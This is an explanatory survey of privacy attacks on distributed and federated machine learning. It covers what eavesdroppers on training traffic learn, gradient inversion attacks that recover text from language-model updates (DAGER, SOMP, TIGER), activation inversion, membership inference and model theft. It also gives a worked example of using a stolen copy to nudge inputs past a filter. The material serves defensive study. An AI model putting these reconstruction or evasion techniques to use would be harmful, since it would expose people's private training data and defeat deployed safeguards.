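# Eavesdropping on distributed machine learning: what a listener learns, the targeted attacks this enables, and how to protect the channels

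## What learning agents send each other and who can overhear it

In distributed machine learning, several machines or programs train a model together, each with part of the data, the computation or the model. Phones improve a keyboard's word suggestions this way, hospitals train on patient records that cannot leave the building, and AI companies spread one large training run over several data centres. The raw data usually stays where it is, but the machines send the results of their work over Wi-Fi, through routers and along fibre that the people running the training often do not control. An outsider with access to that path can record these messages. How useful the recording is depends on what the messages contain and whether the outsider can read them.

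### Gradients, parameters and rounds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the network on examples, summarizes its errors in a single number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient guides this adjustment. It has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. Training computes the gradient from the examples, so the gradient depends on them.

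In federated learning the examples stay with their owners, called clients, and a central server coordinates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google, with phones in mind. Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model (the downlink). Each client trains that model on its own data, often for several passes, and sends back an update (the uplink). The server averages the updates, and the next round begins. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, write the averaging step as

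$$f_t = f_{t-1} + \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} U_i$$

where $f_{t-1}$ is the old model, $f_t$ the new one, $m$ the number of clients in the round, $U_i$ the update from client $i$, and $\eta$ the step size. Suppose one parameter stands at 0.50, three clients propose changes of +0.02, +0.04 and −0.03, and $\eta$ is 1. The mean is +0.01 and the new value is 0.51. Someone who sees only the old and new models learns the mean. Someone who reads the uplinks learns all three proposals and who made them.

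The original version weights each client by its number of examples, and its clients return their full parameters after training instead of the change. A listener who also captured the downlink can still recover the change by subtracting the model sent to the client from the model it returned, but one who missed the downlink cannot. If the client took a single training step, dividing the change by the step size gives the gradient. After many local steps, the change combines many gradients and is harder to interpret.

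These messages are large. One of the digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues tested has 1,663,370 parameters, which at four bytes each is about 6.7 megabytes in each direction per round. They expected phones to take part only a few times a day, while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so the traffic comes in long bursts over a wireless link.

A model update can reveal private data even though, as McMahan and colleagues correctly argued, it can never contain more information than the raw data and generally contains much less. In an example from their footnote, a model takes a tally of the words in a text as input, and the client sends the total gradient. The non-zero entries then show exactly which words the user typed. Reconstructing data from the updates of dense networks is harder but also possible.

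### What crosses the wire in other arrangements

Peer-to-peer averaging does away with the server. Each agent keeps its own state and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' states. In gossip versions the contacts are random, which, as *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) points out, lets training carry on when some devices drop out. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Privacy in Distributed Computing Part I*, give the basic rule:

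$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Each agent $i$ sends its current state to its neighbours, then updates it to a weighted average of its own state and theirs. For example, a group of employees might use this method to find their average salary. Each employee's starting state is their own salary, so their first message reveals it. Even a listener who misses that message can work out everyone's starting value from a run of consecutive states at a single node, if the listener knows the weights and the network's structure meets a condition called observability.

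When the agents are training a model, each also takes a gradient step, and the rule becomes $x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j(t) - \epsilon_t \nabla f_i(x_i(t))$. An outsider who reads the messages of agent $i$ and all its neighbours, and knows the weights and the step size $\epsilon_t$, can solve for the gradient. Removing the server removes one party that sees everything, but gives a listener more links to intercept. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which fewer aggregating nodes reduce exposure but increase the need for trust, and frequent updates leak more.

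Machines doing data-parallel training in a cluster communicate more often. Each holds a copy of the model, computes a gradient on its own slice of the data, and combines it with the others' gradients at every step. Early systems collected gradients at central parameter servers. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) traces the later move to ring all-reduce, in which machines pass partial sums around a circle, so much of what any one link carries is already a sum over several machines. For years, outsiders had little chance to overhear this traffic because it stayed inside one building.

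Training traffic now sometimes travels between data centres. In DiLoCo, each site trains alone for a set number of steps, then exchanges the accumulated change in its parameters. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea back to federated learning, and the two look much alike to a listener. Google DeepMind (2026) used a successor, Decoupled DiLoCo, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over wide-area links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each site sends fragments of its parameters to a central synchronizer, along with running counts of its training steps and of the tokens (pieces of text) it has processed. A listener on that link would collect the model piece by piece, plus a log of the run's progress. The values sent may be less precise than usual. In simulations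 of long-haul fibre, Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, found that 5 bits per value were enough on a small task, against the usual 16. Model weights also travel between data centres after pretraining. *TensorHub* (2026) describes trainers in one data centre sending fresh weights to machines in another, which generate the outputs for reinforcement learning.

Split learning divides a model between a client and a server. The client runs the first layers on its data, up to a "cut layer", and sends that layer's output, the activations, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers and sends back the gradient the client needs to adjust its part (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems*). This traffic is finer-grained than in federated learning. In the version that *LightSplit* (2026) studies, every training step sends one activation and returns one gradient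 for each example, whereas a federated update mixes everything the client trained on. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) reports attacks that infer labels and reconstruct data from activations alone, so withholding the gradients would not be enough to protect the data.

Some agents also exchange messages to coordinate their actions. Reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards, can learn what to say as well as what to do. *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that in systems such as CommNet and TarMAC, the messages are vectors of numbers whose meaning arises in training. A listener therefore receives numbers without being told what they mean. The survey *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) describes how agents built on language models negotiate, plan and settle conflicts, mostly in ordinary text. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model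 Augmentation* (2026) counts the fact that a human supervisor can read such messages without decoding them as a practical benefit, but anyone listening on an unencrypted link can read them too. In a newer group of methods, language-model agents send each other internal states instead of text, so a listener again receives unlabelled numbers.

### What it means to protect a channel

Network engineers want three properties from a protected channel, which *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) lists separately. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the content. Integrity means the receiver can detect any change made on the way. Authentication means each end can verify who the other end is.

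A system can encrypt its messages flawlessly without authenticating who receives them, so a client may be sending its updates to an impostor. The design in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) authenticates its channels but does not rely on them for secrecy. It splits each update into random-looking shares that travel over different links. A listener who hears only some of these links learns nothing about the update, but one who hears every link that carries shares can reconstruct it.

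Integrity matters even though most of the millions of noisy numbers in an update tolerate errors. Reddy found that in a compressed update, a few bits set the scale for a whole block of values, and an error rate of one in a million on those bits ended a training run of a 70-million-parameter language model. This was one simulated run with random errors, and an attacker who could choose the bits would need fewer errors.

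None of the three properties hides metadata: the size, timing and direction of packets, and the addresses at both ends.

### Four adversaries

Engineers call an attack passive if it accesses traffic without modifying it, and active if it modifies the traffic. Barnes (2015) notes in *Confidentiality Threat Model* that a passive attack can still require effort, such as breaking into a device to listen. Of the two outsiders in the table below, one is passive and the other is active. The other two adversaries are insiders, and encrypting the link doesn't stop them from reading the messages because the messages are addressed to them.

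| Adversary | Where it stands | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper | Outside, on or near a link | Full messages if readable, otherwise metadata | Record and infer |
| Active interceptor | Outside, on the path | The same | Also drop or delay messages, and alter or forge them where integrity and authentication are missing |
| Honest-but-curious server | Inside, at the end of every client's link | The global model and, without secure aggregation, every client's update | Infer, while following the protocol |
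| Malicious participant | Inside, as a client or agent | The global model, its own data and whatever its peers send it | Infer, and send crafted updates (poisoning) |

Papers differ in which adversaries they consider. In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in IoT Systems*, Cartmell and Williams (2026) distinguish between the server, the client and the external eavesdropper, but do not include an active interceptor. *MedHE* (2025), a design for hospitals, considers a listener who hears all traffic but cannot change it. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) assumes a much stronger adversary, who hears all communication, injects messages and takes over parties by obtaining their keys. Many papers leave out external attackers. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) places its attacker at the server, and *Efficient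 Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) assumes that the channels are secure against outsiders. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), lists external adversaries among the roles, but its overview of attack classes has columns only for participants and servers.

Most published attacks have to be reinterpreted before they apply to an eavesdropper. An outsider who can read both directions of a client's link has nearly the same information about that client as the server does, so results about curious servers carry over. The listener may still have to work out the model's architecture and training settings, and sees only the traffic of clients on that link. Once the link is encrypted, those results still apply to the server but no longer to the outsider.

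A network eavesdropper can also be a participant. Severi and colleagues point out that a federated system of phones is open, so a network attacker can enrol its own device and receive the global model each round like any other client. The attacker is still an outsider on the other clients' links.

### Three levels of visibility, and where a listener can sit

Severi and colleagues distinguish three levels of what a network attacker sees, and the distinction is useful well beyond their own attack.

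- **Readable traffic.** The listener gets the content of every message. They treat this as a worst case and do not expect it in practice, though some training software still sends messages unencrypted.
- **Encrypted traffic with visible metadata.** The listener can work out which clients took part in each round but cannot read their updates. This is the typical deployment.
- **Encrypted traffic from only some agents.** The listener has the same metadata, for a fixed subset of the clients.

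How much a listener can overhear depends largely on its position. A listener physically close enough to pick up a wireless client's radio signal hears that client and perhaps its neighbours. A listener at the access point, the device that joins the wireless network to the wired one, can observe every client behind it. *FLARE* (2025) places a passive attacker there, who tells the clients apart by their hardware addresses and uses traffic fingerprinting to infer what type of model each one is training. Wi-Fi encryption also ends at the access point, so whoever controls that device can read whatever the training software left unencrypted.

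*OPSEC Practices* (Kaeo, 2007) notes that controlling a host on the path between two parties is enough for a passive attack. Compromising a router is harder than listening from a café, but the router may carry many clients' traffic. Some systems relay messages through intermediate computers, which Severi and colleagues judge somewhat easier to compromise than routers. A network operator, or a government with influence over one, may see a whole region's traffic. Severi and colleagues consider this case especially relevant when the people an attacker wants to affect live in one area, and give the example of censoring a word-prediction model for a country's minority language.

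### From capture to action

That example is a targeted attack, which is aimed at a chosen person, class, client, agent or moment and leaves most other behaviour intact. Severi and colleagues contrast it with an availability attack, which lowers overall accuracy. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because a model that fails for one group can still pass its general tests. Severi and colleagues always target one class of the learning task in their experiments, but the definition here is wider because a listener may care about a single patient or robot.

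An attack that starts from listening has four steps:

1. **Capture:** record the traffic.
2. **Inference:** work out from it something about the data, the model or the agents.
3. **Choice of target:** decide whom or what to go after, and when.
4. **Action:** do the thing that causes the harm.

A passive listener can always carry out the first step, and can also carry out the second and third if the traffic is readable. For example, in Severi and colleagues' method for choosing clients, the attacker takes some examples of the target class, measures the model's loss on them before and after each client's update, and ranks the clients by how much their updates reduce it. The captured messages contain everything needed for this calculation except the examples.

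When traffic is encrypted, a listener can still see which clients took part in each round. Ranking the clients also requires the global model after each round, which an outsider cannot read. Severi and colleagues' attacker gets the model by joining as a client. It still sees only the combined effect of each round, so it has to average over many rounds to separate the clients who matter from those who happened to be present. A listener who stays outside must choose targets using cruder information, such as where a client is, when it is active or what kind of model its traffic resembles.

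Whether the fourth step needs anyone besides the eavesdropper depends on the aim. If the aim is to learn what is in one patient's record or to obtain a copy of the model, a successful inference is itself the harm, and the eavesdropper never has to interfere with the traffic. Changing what the model or the agents do requires either an active interceptor to drop or alter messages or a participant to send poisoned updates.

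## Recovering training data from captured updates

Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from the update computed from them. In papers, the attacker is usually an honest-but-curious server, but an eavesdropper who reads both directions of a client's link can also run the attack. Success depends heavily on the kind of data. The attack can recover every word of a short sentence but often returns only noise for a photograph.

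### The exact case

A linear layer is one of the simplest parts of a neural network. Each of its units multiplies the input values by its weights and adds a constant called the bias, which gives $z = w \cdot x + b$. Write $\delta$ for how fast the loss changes with $z$. The gradient for the bias is then $\delta$ itself and the gradient for the weights is $\delta x$, so one division recovers the input:

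$$x = \frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

Suppose a listener captures a bias gradient of 0.5 and weight gradients of 1.0, −0.5 and 2.0. Dividing each weight gradient by 0.5 gives 2, −1 and 4, which is exactly the input. If this is the network's first layer, the input is the client's raw data, for instance three standardized lab results. The division fails only if the bias gradient $\delta$ is zero. Many networks follow each unit with a ReLU, which turns negative outputs into zero, and an example that leaves the unit at zero contributes nothing to its gradient.

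Clients usually train on several examples at once and average the gradients, which blurs the result. Add a second example with the input 2, 3, 0 and a bias gradient of 1.5. The bias gradients now sum to 2.0 and the weight gradients to 4.0, 4.0 and 2.0. (Averaging halves all of them and leaves the ratio unchanged.) The division gives 2, 2, 1, which is neither input but a mix of one quarter of the first and three quarters of the second. For a batch of $B$ examples, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, write the result as

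$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\delta_j}{\sum_k \delta_k}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the bias gradient that example $j$ would produce alone.

The listener cannot tell from the numbers 2, 2, 1 alone that they are a mix. A garbled photograph is easy to recognize, but a reconstructed row of plausible ages and incomes may belong to nobody. Diana and colleagues solve both problems with an attack in which the server rewrites the model's first layer before sending it out. The server chooses weights and biases that separate the records over several rounds, and an algebraic test certifies when it has isolated a single record. A passive listener cannot use this attack because it requires altering the model, but an active interceptor could try it on clients that accept a model altered in transit.

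A passive attacker cannot change the model. Even so, if a ReLU unit happens to respond to only one example in the batch, its gradient reveals that example exactly. Other methods combine the gradients of many units, and Diana and colleagues cite passive attacks of this type that recover batches of up to 200 examples. These attacks require the batch to have fewer examples than each input has values, which is usually true for images and text but rarely for tables of records.

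### Searching for a matching gradient

In a deep network the listener generally has no such formula for the whole input. Zhu, Liu and Han replaced it in 2019 with a search for data that would have produced the same gradient:

$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \arg\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,y),\; g^*\big)$$

Here $g^*$ is the captured gradient, $\theta$ the parameters of the model that the client received, $x$ and $y$ the guessed input and label, and $d$ a measure of distance. The search has four steps:

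1. Start with a guess, often random noise.
2. Run the guess through the client's model and compute the gradient it would have produced.
3. Measure how far that gradient is from the captured one.
4. Adjust the guess to shrink the distance, then return to step 2, typically thousands of times.

Zhu and colleagues' public code worked on a small, shallow network. A year later, Geiping and colleagues reached deeper networks and larger images by comparing only the gradients' directions and penalizing noisy reconstructions. According to Valadi and colleagues' *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the attacks' objective has hardly changed since. Later attacks improved mostly by using extra information or easier conditions.

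Step 2 requires one client's update and the exact model from which the client computed it, so a listener usually has to capture both the uplink and the downlink. A listener who missed the downlink might still get the model by enrolling a device as a client or, in the first round of fine-tuning a public model, by downloading it. Many attacks also assume that the attacker knows the batch size, the labels or the length of each text. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates from the listener.

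An eavesdropper who captures both the downlink and the uplink can learn more than the gradient. Many vision models use batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network by the mean and variance of the current batch. The model also keeps a running average of these statistics, which clients may send along with the parameters. With the usual settings, the new running average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the batch's own value. If the downlink carries a running mean of 0.50 and the uplink carries 0.53, the batch's own mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. An attacker can then steer the search for the training data towards guesses with the same statistics. The calculation is exact only after a single local training step. Valadi and colleagues introduced this calculation to strengthen their attack, so that a failure would be more informative.

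### How often images come back

In the study, first posted in 2025 and since revised, most of the attacks failed even under conditions that favoured the attacker: a batch of one image, one local training step and known labels. On full-size photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, only one of five modern classifiers, Swin-T, leaked anything recognizable. The recovered images showed coarse shapes and colours, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise.

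| Model | Setting | Recognizable reconstruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | ImageNet, one image | Partly |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, two images | No |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, one image | No |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T | Adapted to tiny images | Yes |
| ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | Adapted to tiny images | No |
| ResNet-18, normalization before each convolution | Tiny images, 16 at a time | Yes |
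| ResNet-18, normalization after each convolution | Tiny images | Only with fixed statistics |
| YOLOv8-nano (object detector) | One image | Faintly, and only with fixed statistics |
| RetinaNet, DETR (object detectors) | One image | No |

"Fixed statistics" means that the client normalizes with stored averages instead of those of the current batch. Clients don't normally train ResNet-18 or YOLOv8-nano this way. Normalizing with the current batch makes the gradient depend on the input in a more complicated way. The two ResNet-18 versions have the same depth and width, yet moving the normalization step stopped the attack, so claims like "ResNets leak" or "transformers leak" are too coarse to help someone assess a system.

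An attack can fail because the gradient lacks the information needed to recover the image or because the search didn't find it. Valadi and colleagues built a probe to help distinguish the two. It follows a straight line from random noise to the true image and stops at points along it. At each point it compares a small step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length, and records whether any random step brings the gradient closer to the captured one than the step towards the true image does. The score is the share of comparisons in which a random step does better. A score of 0 means the step towards the true image always gives the closest match, and a score near 1 means the gradient gives the search no useful direction. The probe needs the true image, so it is a test for defenders, and it takes much less computation than running an attack.

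In normal training, the three object detectors scored between 0.88 and 0.97, which explains why the attacks on them failed. YOLOv8-nano with fixed statistics scored 0.00, and the attack on it worked. But a low score does not guarantee success. On tiny images, the attack failed against both ViT-B/16, which scored 0.09, and ConvNeXt-T, which scored 0.01. When the search started from a noisy copy of the true image, the results for these two models were only as good as that copy, which suggests that many different images fit the gradient about equally well.

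The study concludes that reconstructing images by gradient matching is unlikely to work in modern, performance-optimized configurations, even at batch size one. The evidence for this is good for the models in the table, but it has gaps. Each setting used a single target image, and at ImageNet size the probe scored 0 for every model, including those that resisted, so the only evidence at that size is that the attacks failed. Small networks trained on low-resolution medical scans resemble the configurations that leaked. The conclusion also excludes attackers who have a learned model of what the images look like. GradViT, an earlier attack that uses statistics from a pretrained network, did reconstruct full-size images from vision transformers. The conclusion also doesn't cover tables of patient data, which were used in the Swedish healthcare pilot that prompted the study.

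### Why text is easier to recover

With text, unlike images, the listener can list every possible input in advance and test each one against the captured update. In the two-example batch from earlier, one unit returned the mix 2, 2, 1. Suppose a second unit weights the examples differently and returns 2, 0, 3. Neither mix is a real input, but together they define the plane that the two real inputs span, $-3a+2b+2c=0$. The listener can check which inputs on its list satisfy this equation. Both 2, −1, 4 and 2, 3, 0 do, but 1, 0, 1 gives −1 and fails.

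A language model takes its tokens from a fixed vocabulary and turns each into a vector of $d$ numbers. Stack the vectors of a batch's $T$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $Z$. The first attention layer, which lets tokens influence one another, multiplies $Z$ by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get a matrix $Q$. The gradient for $W_Q$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

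so each of its columns is a mix of the token vectors. If $T$ is smaller than $d$ and $\partial L/\partial Q$ has full rank, the columns span exactly the same space as the tokens in the batch. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, restate this theorem from DAGER, an attack that Petrov and others published in 2024. DAGER checks which vocabulary tokens lie in that space, and an absent token is unlikely to lie there by chance. In a model that reads from left to right, each vector in the second layer depends only on the tokens up to that point. DAGER can therefore build up the sentences in order, checking partial sequences against the second layer's gradient.

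DAGER works very well on single short texts. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran it on sentences of fewer than 30 words from the Enron emails, one at a time. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in individual words, here on a scale from 0 to 100. DAGER scored 100 on GPT-2 and 96 on Llama-2-7B. Deleting 99% of the gradient's entries at random did not change either score.

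The results for text and images differ because they come from different kinds of attack. Gradient matching also does badly on text. In *SOMP*'s tests on film reviews (Li and Li, 2026), a matching attack called LAMP scored 32 on a single review with the model GPT-J-6B, while DAGER scored 99. DAGER does better because it has a finite list of candidates to test. Images have no such list, so a listener who knows the space that contains an image still has to find one point among infinitely many.

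### Larger batches and noisy gradients

DAGER cannot identify the true tokens when a batch contains so many that their vectors span the whole space, because every candidate then passes its test. Eight reviews at Li and Li's limit of 512 tokens would contain 4,096 tokens, as many as GPT-J-6B has dimensions. The pass-or-fail test also breaks if small errors push the true tokens slightly outside the space it checks.

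SOMP, from March 2026, addresses the first problem in three stages. It first scores tokens by how well they fit the gradients of the individual attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention layer, and keeps a few thousand candidates. It then assembles these into sentences, favouring ones that fit the gradient and read fluently. Finally, it computes the gradient each candidate sentence would produce and looks for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the captured one. It picks the sentence that matches best, accounts for its contribution, and picks the next to match what remains. This last stage undoes the averaging, and removing it hurt the results more than removing any other part.

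On GPT-J-6B with batches of eight film reviews, SOMP scored 88 on ROUGE-1 and DAGER scored 69. At 16 reviews the gap was wider, 76 against 32, on a stricter measure that rewards the right words in the right order. (Li and Li label this measure ROUGE-L in one table, but in another they label the same figures for smaller batches ROUGE-2.) They tested batches of up to 128 reviews on GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B and report that they still recovered meaningful text, though they show the results above 16 only as a graph. The attack also worked on German, Chinese, Italian and French text. It needs little computing power, taking 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card for a batch of 16 reviews on the much smaller GPT-2.

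TIGER, from June 2026, addresses the second problem. It replaces the pass-or-fail test with a distance, starts from guessed token vectors, and moves them closer to the spaces that the gradients of 15 layers define. It picks the nearest real token for each vector only at the end. Kalikman and colleagues added random noise to the gradients of Gemma-3-4B before attacking texts of 16 tokens. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise.

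| Noise $\sigma$ | DAGER, 1 text | TIGER, 1 text | DAGER, 8 texts | TIGER, 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 0 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 19.4 |

Rounding gradients to a common 16-bit format has a similar effect. DAGER's score fell to zero, while TIGER's fell only from 99.1 to 94.5 for batches of four. Training traffic often uses such formats, so DAGER's failure on a real capture would be weak evidence that the text is safe.

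TIGER works less well on encoder models because they read a whole text at once, so the attacker can't recover it word by word. On EmbeddingGemma-300M it scored 91 for one text and 60 for a batch of 16. A little noise cut those scores to 48 and 22. It still recovered far more than LAMP without noise, although the words were often in the wrong order.

Neither attack has been tested against full differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the gradient before adding noise and tracks the total privacy loss. Li and Li tested noise alone on GPT-2 with one text at a time, and SOMP's score fell from 78 at $\sigma$ = 0.00001 to 10 at $\sigma$ = 0.0005. Kalikman and colleagues describe their tests as reconstruction in a setting defended by differential privacy, but they too only added noise. They found that fine-tuning accuracy barely fell until $\sigma$ exceeded 0.01,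 ten times the largest value they tested against the attack, so a defender could have used considerably more noise on that task with little loss of accuracy.

### Several steps of local training

Li and Li found that mixing many local steps in federated averaging does little to protect text. With GPT-2 and a collection of film-review snippets, SOMP scored 99 on ROUGE-1 after two local epochs (passes through the client's data) and about 95 after 10 or 20. Smaller training steps helped the attacker, probably because fine-tuning at low learning rates barely changes the model, so the update the client sends still resembles a single large gradient.

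For images, extra steps probably help the defender, because the attacker loses the exact batch statistics and must account for a longer sequence of unknown computations. The search already fails on most modern models after one step. Local batch size matters for both images and text. A second photograph in the batch was enough to defeat the attack on Swin-T, but a language model's batch must contain thousands of tokens before the space test stops excluding candidates, and SOMP still recovers text beyond that point.

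### Captured activations

Split learning sends the activations for each example separately, so a listener doesn't have to work out what each example contributed to an average. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested an attack that recovers text from the outputs of GPT-2 small's last layer, one token at a time. The attack adjusts a guessed vector until the model produces the captured activation, then finds the real tokens nearest to that vector and runs them through the model to check them. The most thorough version recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly.

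An existing method called SIPIT did even better. It recovered every one of 100 prompts of the same kind, taking about 0.65 seconds per token against roughly 30 for the new attack. The SIPIT paper also proves that, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, two different texts never produce the same last-layer activations, so each set of activations has only one correct answer. An eavesdropper using the slower attack can tell when it has gone wrong, because the mismatch between the captured activations and those of the recovered text jumps at the first mistaken token. Its mistakes were mostly on common words such as "the" and "of". It recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly, and those are often the parts of a text that most need protecting.

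All of this requires white-box access to the model, which is hard for an outsider to get in split learning because the client's layers never cross the link and change as training proceeds. A listener has a better chance if the client started from a public model and its layers have changed little or not at all. The study covers inference rather than training, uses ten-token English texts and one small model, and tests no defences. It shows that activations can be as sensitive as the text itself, but not how easily a listener could exploit activations captured during training.

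### Checking whether a record was used

A listener who cannot reconstruct any training data may still be able to tell whether a particular record was used in training, which is called membership inference. This information can be sensitive by itself, for example if the clients are clinics training on patients with one disease.

To check whether a client trained on a particular record, the listener needs a copy of it. One simple test, adapted from Severi and colleagues' method for ranking clients, compares how much a client's update lowers the loss on the record with how much it lowers the loss on similar records the client did not have. An unusually large drop suggests that the client trained on the record but does not prove it, because training on a near-duplicate would have much the same effect. For text, the listener can also use the space test. If some of a sentence's tokens lie outside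 the space that the gradient defines, the sentence was probably not in the batch. An update that resists image reconstruction may still reveal whether a record was used, because confirming a guess takes much less information than producing a picture.

### Disguising the text before training

One defense against attacks that recover text is to train on substitute text, so that an attacker recovers the substitute instead of the original. GHOST, a method by Feng and colleagues, replaces every token before training begins. Its threat model includes an eavesdropper on the link between client and server. GHOST searches for substitutes whose vectors are close to the original's but whose meanings differ, then chooses the ones that best preserve the model's internal values, so that the model still learns something useful. A sentence about a compromise ending six months of stalled negotiations became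 "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions."

DAGER then recovers the disguised sentence. Its ROUGE-1 score against the original emails fell from 100 to 4 on GPT-2 and from 96 to 2 on Llama-2-7B. Feng and colleagues also tested attackers who already had the full disguised text and knew every setting of the method. Five strategies for reversing the substitutions, including a language model trained to do so, scored at most 29. But word-overlap scores can overstate how well a defence like this one works. In the example, "ends" became "concluded" and "six" became "THREE", which count as complete misses but preserve some of the meaning. GHOST also provides no mathematical limit on what a better attack might recover.

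The disguise makes the trained model worse, by widely varying amounts. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, DeBERTa-v3-large's accuracy fell from 94% to 92%, while the smaller DeBERTa-v3-base's fell from 94% to 69%. On the Enron emails, GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 11 to 19. A client that worries only about outsiders can encrypt the link instead, which doesn't make the model worse, so the disguise makes more sense when the client also distrusts the server.

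## Copying the model from captured messages

In federated averaging, a listener who can read the downlink can copy the model directly from the last broadcast before training ends. Copying is harder when the listener hears messages in only one direction or misses some, or when the learner mixes decoys into its traffic.

### Why the model is worth stealing

Xu, Xu and Yang point out in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2020) that a sophisticated model can be worth millions. A thief avoids the cost of training and lowers the value of the original. Owners who give the finished model to every user lose little if someone copies it early. Other owners keep the parameters on their own servers and let users only submit inputs and read outputs. An eavesdropper who records the training traffic gets around that restriction.

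A stolen model also helps an attacker fool the deployed system. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how the model's output changes with each part of the input, then nudge every part in the direction that helps. If $s(x)$ is the score a filter gives to input $x$, one such step is

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the nudge. Take a filter that scores three input values as $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ and blocks anything above zero. The input 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 scores 0.3, so the filter blocks it. Moving each value by 0.1 against its weight gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, which scores −0.05 and passes. An image has thousands of values, so much smaller nudges can add up to the same effect. The copy doesn't have to be exact either. An attacker who believed the weights were 1.9, −1.1 and 0.6 would have computed the same altered input, because only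 their signs matter here. Without any copy, the attacker would have to experiment on the live system, where the operator might notice.

Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so attacks on text work differently. In *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2023) describe someone who joins the training of a hate-speech classifier, copies its parameters, and uses the copy to train a text generator whose output the classifier fails to flag. They cite earlier work for training the generator, and their own experiments measure how well the listener's classifier performs.

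To run a copy, the thief also needs the architecture, which client software usually contains and which even encrypted traffic can hint at.

### Full parameters or only changes

Maity and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, studied a listener who hears one client's uplink and tries to keep track of that client's model. They define the model's protection at round $t$ as

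$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x^c_t - x^a_t\|^2\big]$$

where $x^c_t$ is the client's parameters and $x^a_t$ the listener's estimate of them. The expectation averages over two kinds of chance: whether the server picks the client in a given round, and whether the listener catches the message. If the client's parameters are 3 and 1 and the estimate is 2 and 1, the squared distance is 1. A protection of zero in the long run means that the listener ends up with the model.

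The result depends on what clients upload. In federated averaging as first published, and in FedProx, FedDyn, FedDANE and FedDC, they upload their full parameters. In MOCHA, SCAFFOLD, FSVRG and FL via STC, they upload only the change from the model they received. (A later passage in the paper attaches the second set of names to the wrong group.)

Sending full parameters provides zero protection, however rarely the listener captures an upload. Each upload contains a complete model, and once training has settled, that model is close to the final one. A listener who catches only 5% of uploads has a 36% chance of missing all of the last 20, but only a 0.6% chance of missing all of the last 100. The proof assumes that training runs forever, so in a short run a listener who catches few uploads may get only an early, poor model.

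A change is useless without the model it applies to. Consider a model with a single parameter, and a listener who somehow knows the client's model after the first round and then adds up the uploads:

| Round | Server sends | Client uploads | Client's model | Listener's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.9 | −0.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | −0.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Before round 2, the other clients' updates put the server's model 0.2 above this client's, and before round 3 they put it 0.3 above. Those differences never cross the uplink, so the estimate is off by their sum, 0.5. For a listener who catches every upload, Maity and Chakrabarti derive a long-run protection of

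$$\Big\|e_0 + p\sum_k r_k\Big\|^2 + p(1-p)\sum_k\|r_k\|^2$$

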